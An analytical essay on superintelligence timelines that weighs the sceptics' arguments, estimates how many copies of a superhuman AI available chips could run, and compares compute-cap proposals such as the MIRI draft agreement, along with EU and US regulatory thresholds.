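In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts more of the other side's evidence but still disagrees. He first endorsed METR's finding, then decided he had given AI too much of the credit. METR had not ruled out faster growth in compute for experiments, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would naturally give them more chips.

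He also doubts that researchers have sped up as much as they report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1.3 and 7.

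His most important objection is that an AI superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to become superhuman at law or medicine. METR's assessment has no bearing on that. Patel answers a similar objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), arguing that general learning ability has measurable proxies, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, and that better learning methods carry over to other fields. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to work for nearly everything. Patel also reports a study he paid for, which found that better training data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better network design did. Most of the improvement came from filtering and generating text, which AI researchers can do without knowing law or medicine.

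This answer is good for written knowledge but weaker for skills people learn from slow or private feedback, such as running a company. Patel himself says present models are worse than people at almost everything, and his argument depends on what better learning methods would add.

Some sceptics doubt that the trends measure anything stable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Time horizons have this problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the usual assumption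 that each tenfold increase is equally hard holds fairly well, so the problem has little effect on an extrapolation that starts at 40 hours. Lewis's argument counts more against claims that AI is "improving exponentially" than against a forecast of when programmers will be twenty times as fast.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work, and they expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity. They also warn that a test such as the bar exam measures little of what a lawyer does. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

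Slow adoption would do little to delay the invention of superhuman AI, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately. It matters more to whether anyone would run millions of copies. Early evidence is against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. But programmers adopt new software more readily than hospitals and courts do.

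### No superhuman AI by the 2050s

Most of these sceptics doubt that superhuman AI will arrive by 2027 or 2030, but don't dispute that it will arrive within decades. Erdil's median estimate of 2040 is well within that period. If nobody restricts AI and no war destroys the chip factories, what would have to be true for superhuman AI still not to exist in 2055?

A plateau in spending would not stop the growth in training compute. If spending on the largest training run stopped growing in 2028 and chips kept improving by 30% to 49% a year, the largest run in 2055 would still use between 150,000 and 6 million times as much compute as Grok 4's. Grok 4 used 900 times as much compute as LLaMA-65B, so that growth would equal about two more steps of the same size. Better methods would add a third step even if they doubled efficiency only every three years.

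A weak feedback loop in AI research would not be enough either, once a Superhuman AI Researcher existed. In the December 2025 median estimate, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took six months, research speed would still double 13 times in 24 years.

So there would have to be some ability that neither scale nor thirty years of research, much of it done with AI's help, could supply. Kokotajlo, who is not a sceptic, named two candidates in December 2025: learning continuously on the job, and learning from as little data as people do. Without them, AI could become superhuman wherever a program can check the answer and remain mediocre elsewhere. Progress in those other fields could then go only as fast as feedback arrived. For example, it takes ten years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life by ten years, so fewer than three such trials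 could be run one after another before 2055.

But people become experts under the same conditions. A surgeon learns from a few thousand operations, which shows that they contain enough information for a system that can use it. The sceptic has to believe that nobody will find a way for AI to learn as efficiently as the brain does, although AI companies have strong incentives to look for one. The sceptic could be right. Moravec's first forecast, for 22 years ahead, was wrong, and a single missing ability could make every method in this section wrong at once, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

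In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. The LEAP experts' median answers to a somewhat different question imply about a 60% chance. The true figure is probably closer to Kokotajlo's, because the case for no AGI depends on one particular obstacle surviving three decades of well-funded research.

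## Counting how many copies could run

A company that finishes training a superhuman AI already has chips that could run many copies of it. The number depends mostly on how much computation each copy needs, which nobody can measure before the system exists. Formulas for the computation needed to train and run a model still give a starting point for an estimate.

### Running a model on the chips that trained it

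Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Suppose the training chips switch to running the finished model and work just as efficiently. In the time that training took, they can produce

6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of a model doesn't affect how many copies its training chips could run. Each copy of a larger model needs more computation, but training that model on the same text in the same time also takes proportionally more chips.

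If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days, the same chips can produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. If a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, that is roughly 8 tokens a second. If we round this up to 10 tokens a second for each copy, the chips could run about 520,000 copies.

Tom Davidson reached a similar figure for GPT-4, estimating that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies on the chips that had trained it, each writing ten words a second. He expected ten times as many copies with each new generation, because he assumed each generation would train on ten times as much text. Developers who keep to 20 training tokens per parameter need a hundred times the compute to use ten times the text, so the number of copies grows only with the square root of training compute.

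Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the assumption that a company would use its training cluster to run millions of copies, because a company that wants better AI needs those chips for experiments and the next training run. The objection is fair, but OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have trained Grok 4 in about eight days. A fleet that can finish a training run in eight days can run about twelve times as many copies as a cluster that needs 100 days, so a developer could keep training and still have chips to run copies.

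### Memory, long texts and larger models

Chips do less useful calculation when they run a model than when they train one. Epoch AI assumes that running a model uses 5% to 30% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 30% to 50% for training. If training ran at 40%, the estimate of 520,000 copies falls to between 65,000 and 390,000. Running the model in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's peak speed, which doubles the number of copies.

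The low efficiency comes mostly from memory. A chip can serve many users each time it reads the model's weights, but it must also fetch stored data about everything each user's copy has read and written so far. This data, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, and users can share it only if their texts begin the same way.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the size of this effect by imagining Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. In this scenario, each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. Epoch adjusted its calculation to match 111 measured runs of an earlier Kimi model.

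| Text read for every 1,000 tokens written | Output of all the chips | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion tokens a second | 14 million |

Long texts cut the count 40-fold, which matters because superhuman AI would presumably work as an agent, and agents accumulate long texts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the work that commercial AI chips do. It also reports that more than 95% of what agents read is already in the cache, so the chips don't have to process it again. The bottom row of the table is probably too pessimistic for agents, because it is based on chips processing all 128,000 tokens afresh each time. The top row is too optimistic, because cached text still takes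 up memory.

With a fixed amount of training compute, a larger model means fewer copies. If a developer makes the model four times larger and trains it on a quarter of the text, D and the number of copies both fall to a quarter.

### Counting by brains and by tokens

The best-known estimate for a real company is Epoch AI's figure of 7 million human-equivalent workers, from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025). It starts from the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI probably used for running models. At about 12% of peak speed, these chips do 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

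They then checked this against usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' software added about 25% more, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two calculations gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, less than the 35 trillion that Google reported processing.

The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day's work. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, a day's work takes 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers. The other approach uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The median estimate of 7 million combines both approaches.

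An older method ignores tokens and divides a company's computing power by a brain's. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would be enough for only about 100,000 workers.

| Method | FLOP for one workday | Workers OpenAI could run in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 100,000 |
| METR's tasks, 8 million tokens a day | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 million |
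| METR's tasks, 0.8 million tokens a day | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 24 million |
| Speed of human thought | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 80 million |

Epoch AI describes its estimate as about 500 times the brain figure. That ratio fits the "tens of millions" of workers in the Denain and colleagues abstract better than it fits the median of 7 million, which is only about 70 times the brain figure.

The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of almost 700. A factor of three arises because the brain method counts computation for 24 hours a day, while the token method counts eight hours of thought a day. The rest arises because GPT-5 can write at the speed of human thought with about 4.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which is 230 times less than the brain estimate.

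That could mean software is far more efficient than the brain, which also has to see, move and keep a body alive. It could also mean a word of human thought involves much more computation than a word from GPT-5, and that GPT-5 uses less partly because it can't do the whole job. The brain figure is also a guess, and one ten times lower would give a million workers. METR's tasks are the best guide of the three because they allow a comparison of finished work, but they cover mostly software and only what the model could already do.

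The estimate is also out of date. It assumed that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total, and Epoch AI now puts the figure for the end of 2025 at 1.7 million. If nothing else changed, the estimate would rise from 7 million workers to about 11 million.

### Estimates for the whole world

Two less formal estimates are also near 7 million. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, calculated from METR's tests that half an hour on an H100 does about as much work as an hour of expert labour. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, under 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* gives 6.8 million for early 2026, assuming that 3.6 million of Nvidia's H200 chips are running models and that an eight-chip server can support 15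 workers.

The estimates agree only by coincidence, because Epoch AI counted one company's chips in 2025, while the other two estimates cover nearly all the world's chips in different years. The blog post also gives each digital employee 100 tokens a second, about twelve times the speed of human thought. At human speed, the same chips would support about 80 million digital employees.

The newest estimate, from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is based on the high-bandwidth memory shipped and expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye calculated how many GB300-class chips this memory could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once with today's most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run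 about 1.9 billion.

These figures assume that the chips do nothing else, and some of the chips may still be waiting for a data centre at the end of 2027. The figures also assume today's models, and a future model that needs more computation per token could run in far fewer copies. Suppose a developer trains a superhuman AI with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days, the size of run that Epoch AI once thought feasible by 2030. Its chips must perform 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per second. If each copy needs as much computation as a brain, they can run 23 million copies. If the developer trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the model has about 40 trillion parameters, and the chips can run 28 million copies at 10 tokens a second each. If the model needs no more computation per token than GPT-5, they can run more than 4 billion.

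Davidson assumed that running costs rise as models grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in 2024 that better methods would keep the cost per token roughly flat, and expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after AGI. GPT-4 eventually cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release, which supports his view, but developers can spend such savings on larger models and longer reasoning. The truth is probably somewhere between the two assumptions, which still leaves the number of copies uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred.

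*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) instead starts from what people would want. Digital minds here are AI systems with visible traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence. The paper's abstract estimates that there will be hundreds of millions of them by 2050, with an uncertainty of several factors of ten. Billions are possible, according to the Shiller summary, and the top of the 95% range for 2050 is about 90 billion.

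Most of the digital minds in the median forecast are companions, personal secretaries and game characters. A virtual friend is active for about six hours a week. One of Shiller's checks on the supply of chips assumes that the minds get 0.01% of the world's AI computing power and run on a model about as demanding as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is far smaller than any plausible superhuman AI. So the forecast is a poor guide to the number of superhuman workers. Its more useful finding is that people's interest and comfort will probably limit the number of digital minds before computing power does. Workers become a large share only in the less likely scenarios with very high totals, because demand for labour, unlike demand for friends, may not depend on how many people there are.

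### How many copies make a worker

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI computation needed to do one person's daily work. One running copy can equal many such workers or a small fraction of one, depending on how many tokens it needs, how often it succeeds, how fast it runs and how many hours it works.

Tokens matter most. The table divides OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day by different amounts per workday.

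| Tokens per workday | Workers |
|---|---|
| 240,000 | 80 million |
| 2 million | 9.5 million |
| 30 million | 630,000 |
| 300 million | 63,000 |

There are two reasons to expect the larger numbers. An eight-hour task can take more tokens than eight one-hour tasks, because on a long project an agent has to reread its notes, plan, check its work and abandon approaches that fail. A superhuman AI may also get some of its quality from trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. If a model succeeds half the time and checking takes little compute, each accepted result takes two attempts on average. If checking takes as much compute as an attempt, each accepted result takes the equivalent of four.

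Milkweed cites a test in which current agents worked on AI research problems for eight hours and read 29 million tokens on average, but wrote only half a million. Counting all these tokens gives OpenAI about 640,000 workers, while counting only the written ones gives 38 million. Neither figure is right, because an agent mostly rereads text that is already in the cache. If 95% of the reading is cached and takes no compute, about 2 million tokens remain, which gives roughly 10 million workers. Cached text does take some compute, so the true number is lower. Published figures for "tokens per workday" are comparable only if they include the same kinds of tokens.

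A copy can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each copy can work as many hours as 4.2 employees. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert their number of agents into the equivalent of 140 to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. They adjust only for hours worked, not for the quality of the work.

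Extra speed is worth more than the same increase in the number of workers. The AI 2027 compute forecast projects that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power at the end of 2027 to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. By volume of thought, that equals 50 million people working around the clock. But a copy that doesn't have to wait for experiments or replies can also finish a year of consecutive steps in a week, which 50 people working at normal speed can't do. Running copies this fast reduces the total work the same chips can do, because they serve fewer copies at once and so fewer copies share each fetch of the model's weights from memory.

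Large numbers of workers are also hard to coordinate. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could make limited progress if nobody can divide up their work and combine the results. Copies of one model have the same training and could exchange information faster than people, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes. Coordination is hardly a problem for jobs that are already separate, such as answering a million clients' legal questions.

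### Whether anyone would pay for them

Models cost less than people for a full day's work, as they do for an hour of debugging. The eight-hour research runs that Milkweed cites cost about $123 each, while the human experts received about $1,855. If a superhuman AI needed 300 million tokens for a workday, ten times as many as those runs used, it would cost about $1,250 at the same average price. That is more than most office workers earn in a day, so companies would first use it for work that only expensive experts can do.

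The price would probably fall. Emberson and Roodman, in another report listed by Epoch AI, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Competition could also lower the price. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that a digital employee's chips, building and power cost about $125 a month, while the customer pays about $2,950 after each company in the supply chain adds its margin.

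Current demand is strong where agents work well. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million per employee per day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, across several agents. The evidence is thinner outside technology companies. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

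It is less clear that demand will keep up with the supply of chips. In May, Epoch AI expected a shortage, because token use was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce tokens grew 3.4-fold. In October, Li and Bye suggested there could be a glut. At current prices, selling only a fifth of the computing power they estimated would bring companies $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but revenue growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

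A glut would be bad for investors, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of copies. Once a company has bought its chips, it is better off selling their use at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep than leaving them idle. Prices would fall until someone found a use for the spare copies. The glut would limit the number of copies later, when companies that had lost money bought fewer chips.

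Electricity is a small part of the cost but could still limit how many copies run. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that one digital employee needs about 650 watts, including cooling. A hundred million would need 65 gigawatts, and a billion would need 650 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of the world's electricity supply. Power companies could not add that much capacity in a few years, however much customers were willing to pay. More efficient chips and models would reduce the power needed.

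Copies would also compete with other uses of the same chips, since the leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The owner of a superhuman AI could outbid most other users, because each hour of chip time could produce an hour of work at the level of the best experts. But the owner might hesitate to put the weights in rented data centres, where someone could steal them, and a government that controlled the system would probably refuse to. The owner might also prefer to keep the copies for its own research, so millions could be running without any customers.

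### A range for the first year and for ten years later

Suppose one developer builds a superhuman AI in 2028 and nobody restricts it. The chips made through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of today's best agents. The developer might use 5% to 10% of those chips for its new model, and each copy might need one to ten times as much computation as one of today's agents. That gives between 170,000 and 17 million copies in the first year, with a geometric mean of about 1.7 million. Running nonstop, 1.7 million copies would work as many hours as 7 million full-time employees.

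The brain method gives nearly the same middle value. If the world has about 125 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, 7% of them running at 12% of their peak speed could do the computation of about 2 million brains. The two methods give very different results for GPT-5, so their agreement here depends on the assumption that a superhuman copy will need several times as much computation as a current agent.

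If spending on chips stays flat after 2028 and chips improve by 30% a year, the stock of chips would grow about 30-fold by 2038. Flat spending is a cautious assumption, because copies that earn money can pay for more chips. Other developers would probably have caught up by then, so the share of the world's chips that run superhuman AI might be five times as large. Together these changes would multiply the number of copies by about 150.

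| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the first year | 170,000 | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| Fall in computation per copy over ten years | none | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Copies ten years later | 25 million | 2.5 billion | 250 billion |

The high figure is about 30 copies for every person alive, and demand or electricity would presumably run out before it was reached. The middle figure is more than twice the number of knowledge workers today. A tenfold fall in ten years is slow by recent standards, but developers may prefer to make the copies more capable instead of cheaper.

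This estimate depends most on the assumption about how much computation a superhuman AI needs to do a day's work. If each copy needed a thousand times as much as a current agent, the developer in this example would start with about 5,000 copies. A requirement that large is possible, since the first system to beat the best experts may do it by reasoning at enormous length. But it would mostly delay the arrival of millions of copies, not prevent it. If the cost of a given performance kept falling 13-fold a year, developers would offset the thousandfold increase in under three years. If it fell only threefold a year, they would need a little over six.

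## Choosing what to restrict and setting a compute cap

A government that wants to prevent or delay superhuman AI can restrict chips, the data centres that house them, training runs, research, or the use of finished models. Each option blocks a different step on the way to millions of superhuman copies, and each also stops some harmless work.

| Target | What a limit would block | How visible it is | Who controls it | Harmless work it would also stop |
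|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and selling chips | Growth in computing power and in the number of copies | High | A handful of manufacturers | New chips for science, advertising and today's chatbots |
| Data centres | The same, and sooner, because the limit reaches chips already sold | High for large sites, poor below about 100 chips | A few cloud companies own the largest | Ordinary cloud computing |
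| Training runs | Growth in the compute behind one model | Medium: outsiders can see the building but not the calculation | About a dozen developers at the largest scale | Large models for harmless purposes |
| Research and publication | Better methods | Low | Thousands of researchers | Much ordinary computer science |
| Deployment | The number of copies and the income from them | High for public services, low for private copies | A few large providers, plus anyone who has the weights | Depends on the rule, possibly very little |

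Limits on data centres and training runs would take effect at once, but a limit on making chips would work slowly. The roughly 50 million H100-equivalents already sold could do more than a thousand training runs the size of Grok 4's each year until they wore out.

Research is the hardest target to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them could test a new idea on a few chips.

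### Why most proposals start with compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the classic case for regulating compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare compute with data, algorithms and talent on four properties: whether outsiders can detect the input, whether its owner can keep others from using it, whether it can be measured, and whether only a few suppliers control it. They rate compute high on all four and the other inputs high on none.

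Chips are easier to restrict than algorithms because they are physical objects. Two people can't use the same chip capacity at once, whereas anyone who downloads a paper can copy the method in it. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Advanced chips also depend on very few companies. TSMC makes most of them, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML sells.

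Most industries have rules about how people use a product, but not about how much of an input goes into making it. Sastry and colleagues think AI needs both kinds of rules, for two reasons. A copy of a model runs on few chips, so regulators can't find every copy, least of all once someone has stolen or published the weights. And a model can do great harm even when deployed on a small scale, for example by designing a virus that others then spread. Their argument also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters for superhuman AI because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one.

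Regulating compute has several weaknesses. It can expose private or commercial information and give governments more power over an important resource. Countries cut off from chips have a reason to build their own supply chain. Some dangerous models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. This last objection is serious for biological weapons but weaker for superhuman AI, which has to be good at virtually everything and so would probably need more compute.

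Better methods are the larger problem, because they reduce the compute needed for any given ability each year. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so regulators can keep track of the leaders. That is a good argument if the aim is to supervise the leaders, but it doesn't help a government that wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, because developers far behind would eventually reach that level too.

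A compute cap can be applied before training because a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance. A rule limiting what a model can do would be more direct, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards comes too late if the model is already dangerous.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Their November 2025 draft is the most detailed design for a compute cap. Under it, the United States and China would lead a halt to development, possibly for decades.

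| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

In the middle tier, a developer would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP before starting a training run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

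At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 90 billion parameters, and 10²² FLOP is enough for one with about 9 billion. With H100s at $2 an hour, the larger run costs about $1.4 million and the smaller one $14,000. Training LLaMA-65B would have required approval, and Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute as the cap allows.

The draft also requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. An owner could run that many unmonitored at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but reaching the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years.

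The limits on research cover four subjects:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across many scattered sites, or to get around the FLOP limits
- the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to let continue under monitoring. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing.

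People could keep using existing models, including ones trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. The technical body could also exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests from the restrictions, including the 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the scale of strong models in August 2025 (DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴), to leave some room for better methods. That room has probably gone, because if methods improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen months of progress make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP equivalent to one of about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2025.

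The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to do much to bring superintelligence closer. This second assumption has held up less well than the first. The draft says that once AI can automate a substantial part of AI development, rules must also cover running models. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that AI can already do this or soon will. If governments adopted the draft unchanged today, the models that now speed up AI research could legally keep running, and only the ban on the research itself would restrict their use for it.

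### Bans and oversight

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier proposal, sets the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. It is stricter in that it would forbid governments and companies to possess or use models above the cap, as well as to develop them. This would have ruled out GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safety rules. The proposal is looser in that it doesn't restrict research. Instead, it relies on a conference, held at least once a year, to revise the thresholds, and the conference is expected to have to lower them. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little compute a developer uses, but the paper doesn't explain how anyone would recognise such a system in time.

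The two proposals also count FLOP differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, which developers now use for little of their training. Scher and colleagues count the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't lower the count by switching number formats.

Most existing and proposed laws use a compute threshold to decide whom to supervise. According to the European Commission, EU law counts a model that generates language as general-purpose AI above 10²³ FLOP and presumes that it poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it has extra duties but may train a model of any size. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that regulators can now demand corrections, have a model withdrawn in serious cases, and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide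 turnover, whichever is higher.

Three bills in the US Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator to test advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, and that the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit even to work on "advanced" AI. The head of a new department would define "advanced" and could revise the definition as the technology changed, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

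Oversight sacrifices much less than a ban if most large models turn out to be safe. It also lets regulators learn from each model they examine. But it works only if they can recognise a dangerous model and are willing to refuse approval. If a rule applies at release, the company will have built the model before regulators decide, and may have been using it in its own research for months.

### How many developers a threshold would catch

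The lower the compute threshold, the more developers a government has to deal with. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, in a list that ends in mid-2025. They came from twelve developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Epoch couldn't tell whether another 22 models reached the threshold.

| Threshold | Models above it by mid-2025 | Forecasts |
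|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | at least 324 | |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100 | |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | at least 33 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 with estimates | about 30 by the start of 2027, 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, over 200 by 2030 |

Scher and colleagues give the figure for 10²⁴ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives the forecasts for 2028, and Epoch AI gives the other forecasts, which cover only notable models. Epoch AI's low and high scenarios for 2030 have 61 and 528 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The difference depends mostly on how much companies invest and how many of them build large models.

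A regulator that wants a steady workload could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would suit a regulator that examines the leading models, but it would be useless as a cap because the threshold rises whenever someone does a larger run.

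A threshold for oversight therefore has to rise over time, or it will cover hundreds of models that are no longer remarkable, while a cap meant to keep a certain ability out of reach has to fall.

### How a cap wears out

Suppose the largest training run today uses F FLOP, the law caps new runs at C, and better methods make training g times as efficient each year. After t years, a run at the cap is worth C × gᵗ in today's terms. It matches today's best model when C × gᵗ = F, so

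t = ln(F/C) / ln(g).

With the largest run at 10²⁷ FLOP and the cap at 10²⁴, F/C is 1,000.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Years until a capped run matches today's best model | Cap in five years that allows no more than 10²⁴ FLOP allows today |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 6 | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 1.2-fold | 38 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |

These are the years until a capped developer catches up with today's best model, which is not superhuman. If developing a superhuman AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, F/C is a million and every figure in the middle column doubles.

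How long a cap holds depends far more on how fast methods improve than on the exact cap. If better methods yield a threefold gain each year, a cap ten times lower holds only about two years longer. If AI makes progress in methods two to three times as fast, as Cotra thinks it has at Anthropic, the yearly gain becomes 9- to 27-fold, and the cap holds for only two to three years.

A fixed cap would therefore work only temporarily. To remain effective, it would have to fall as fast as methods improve, which would soon become intrusive. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to drop from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach home computers within about three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone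 could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Neither proposal lowers its cap automatically. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. A cap that fell by a set amount each year unless both countries agreed to stop it would be safer, because during a deadlock it would keep tightening instead of becoming less effective.

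The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. They point out that progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps, which average rates don't show. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. To bring a threefold yearly gain down to 1.2-fold, the restrictions would have to prevent about five sixths of progress on a logarithmic scale (1 − ln 1.2 / ln 3).

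Much depends on the MIRI draft's ban on research aimed at improving general-purpose AI, which is very hard to enforce. The experiments in which Claude Opus 5.5 outdid human experts used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, less than a hundredth of what the draft lets anyone use without approval, so monitoring compute would not reveal banned research of this kind.

A cap may slow some of this research by itself. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important innovations before 2023 saved far more compute in large models than in small ones. Sastry and colleagues note that some insights may emerge only at large scale. If half of the measured progress depended on ever larger runs, a cap that ended such runs would cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to about 1.7-fold. A capped developer would then need nearly 13 years, instead of six, to match today's best model. Research limits would have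 to prevent only two thirds of the remaining progress to reduce the yearly gain to 1.2-fold.

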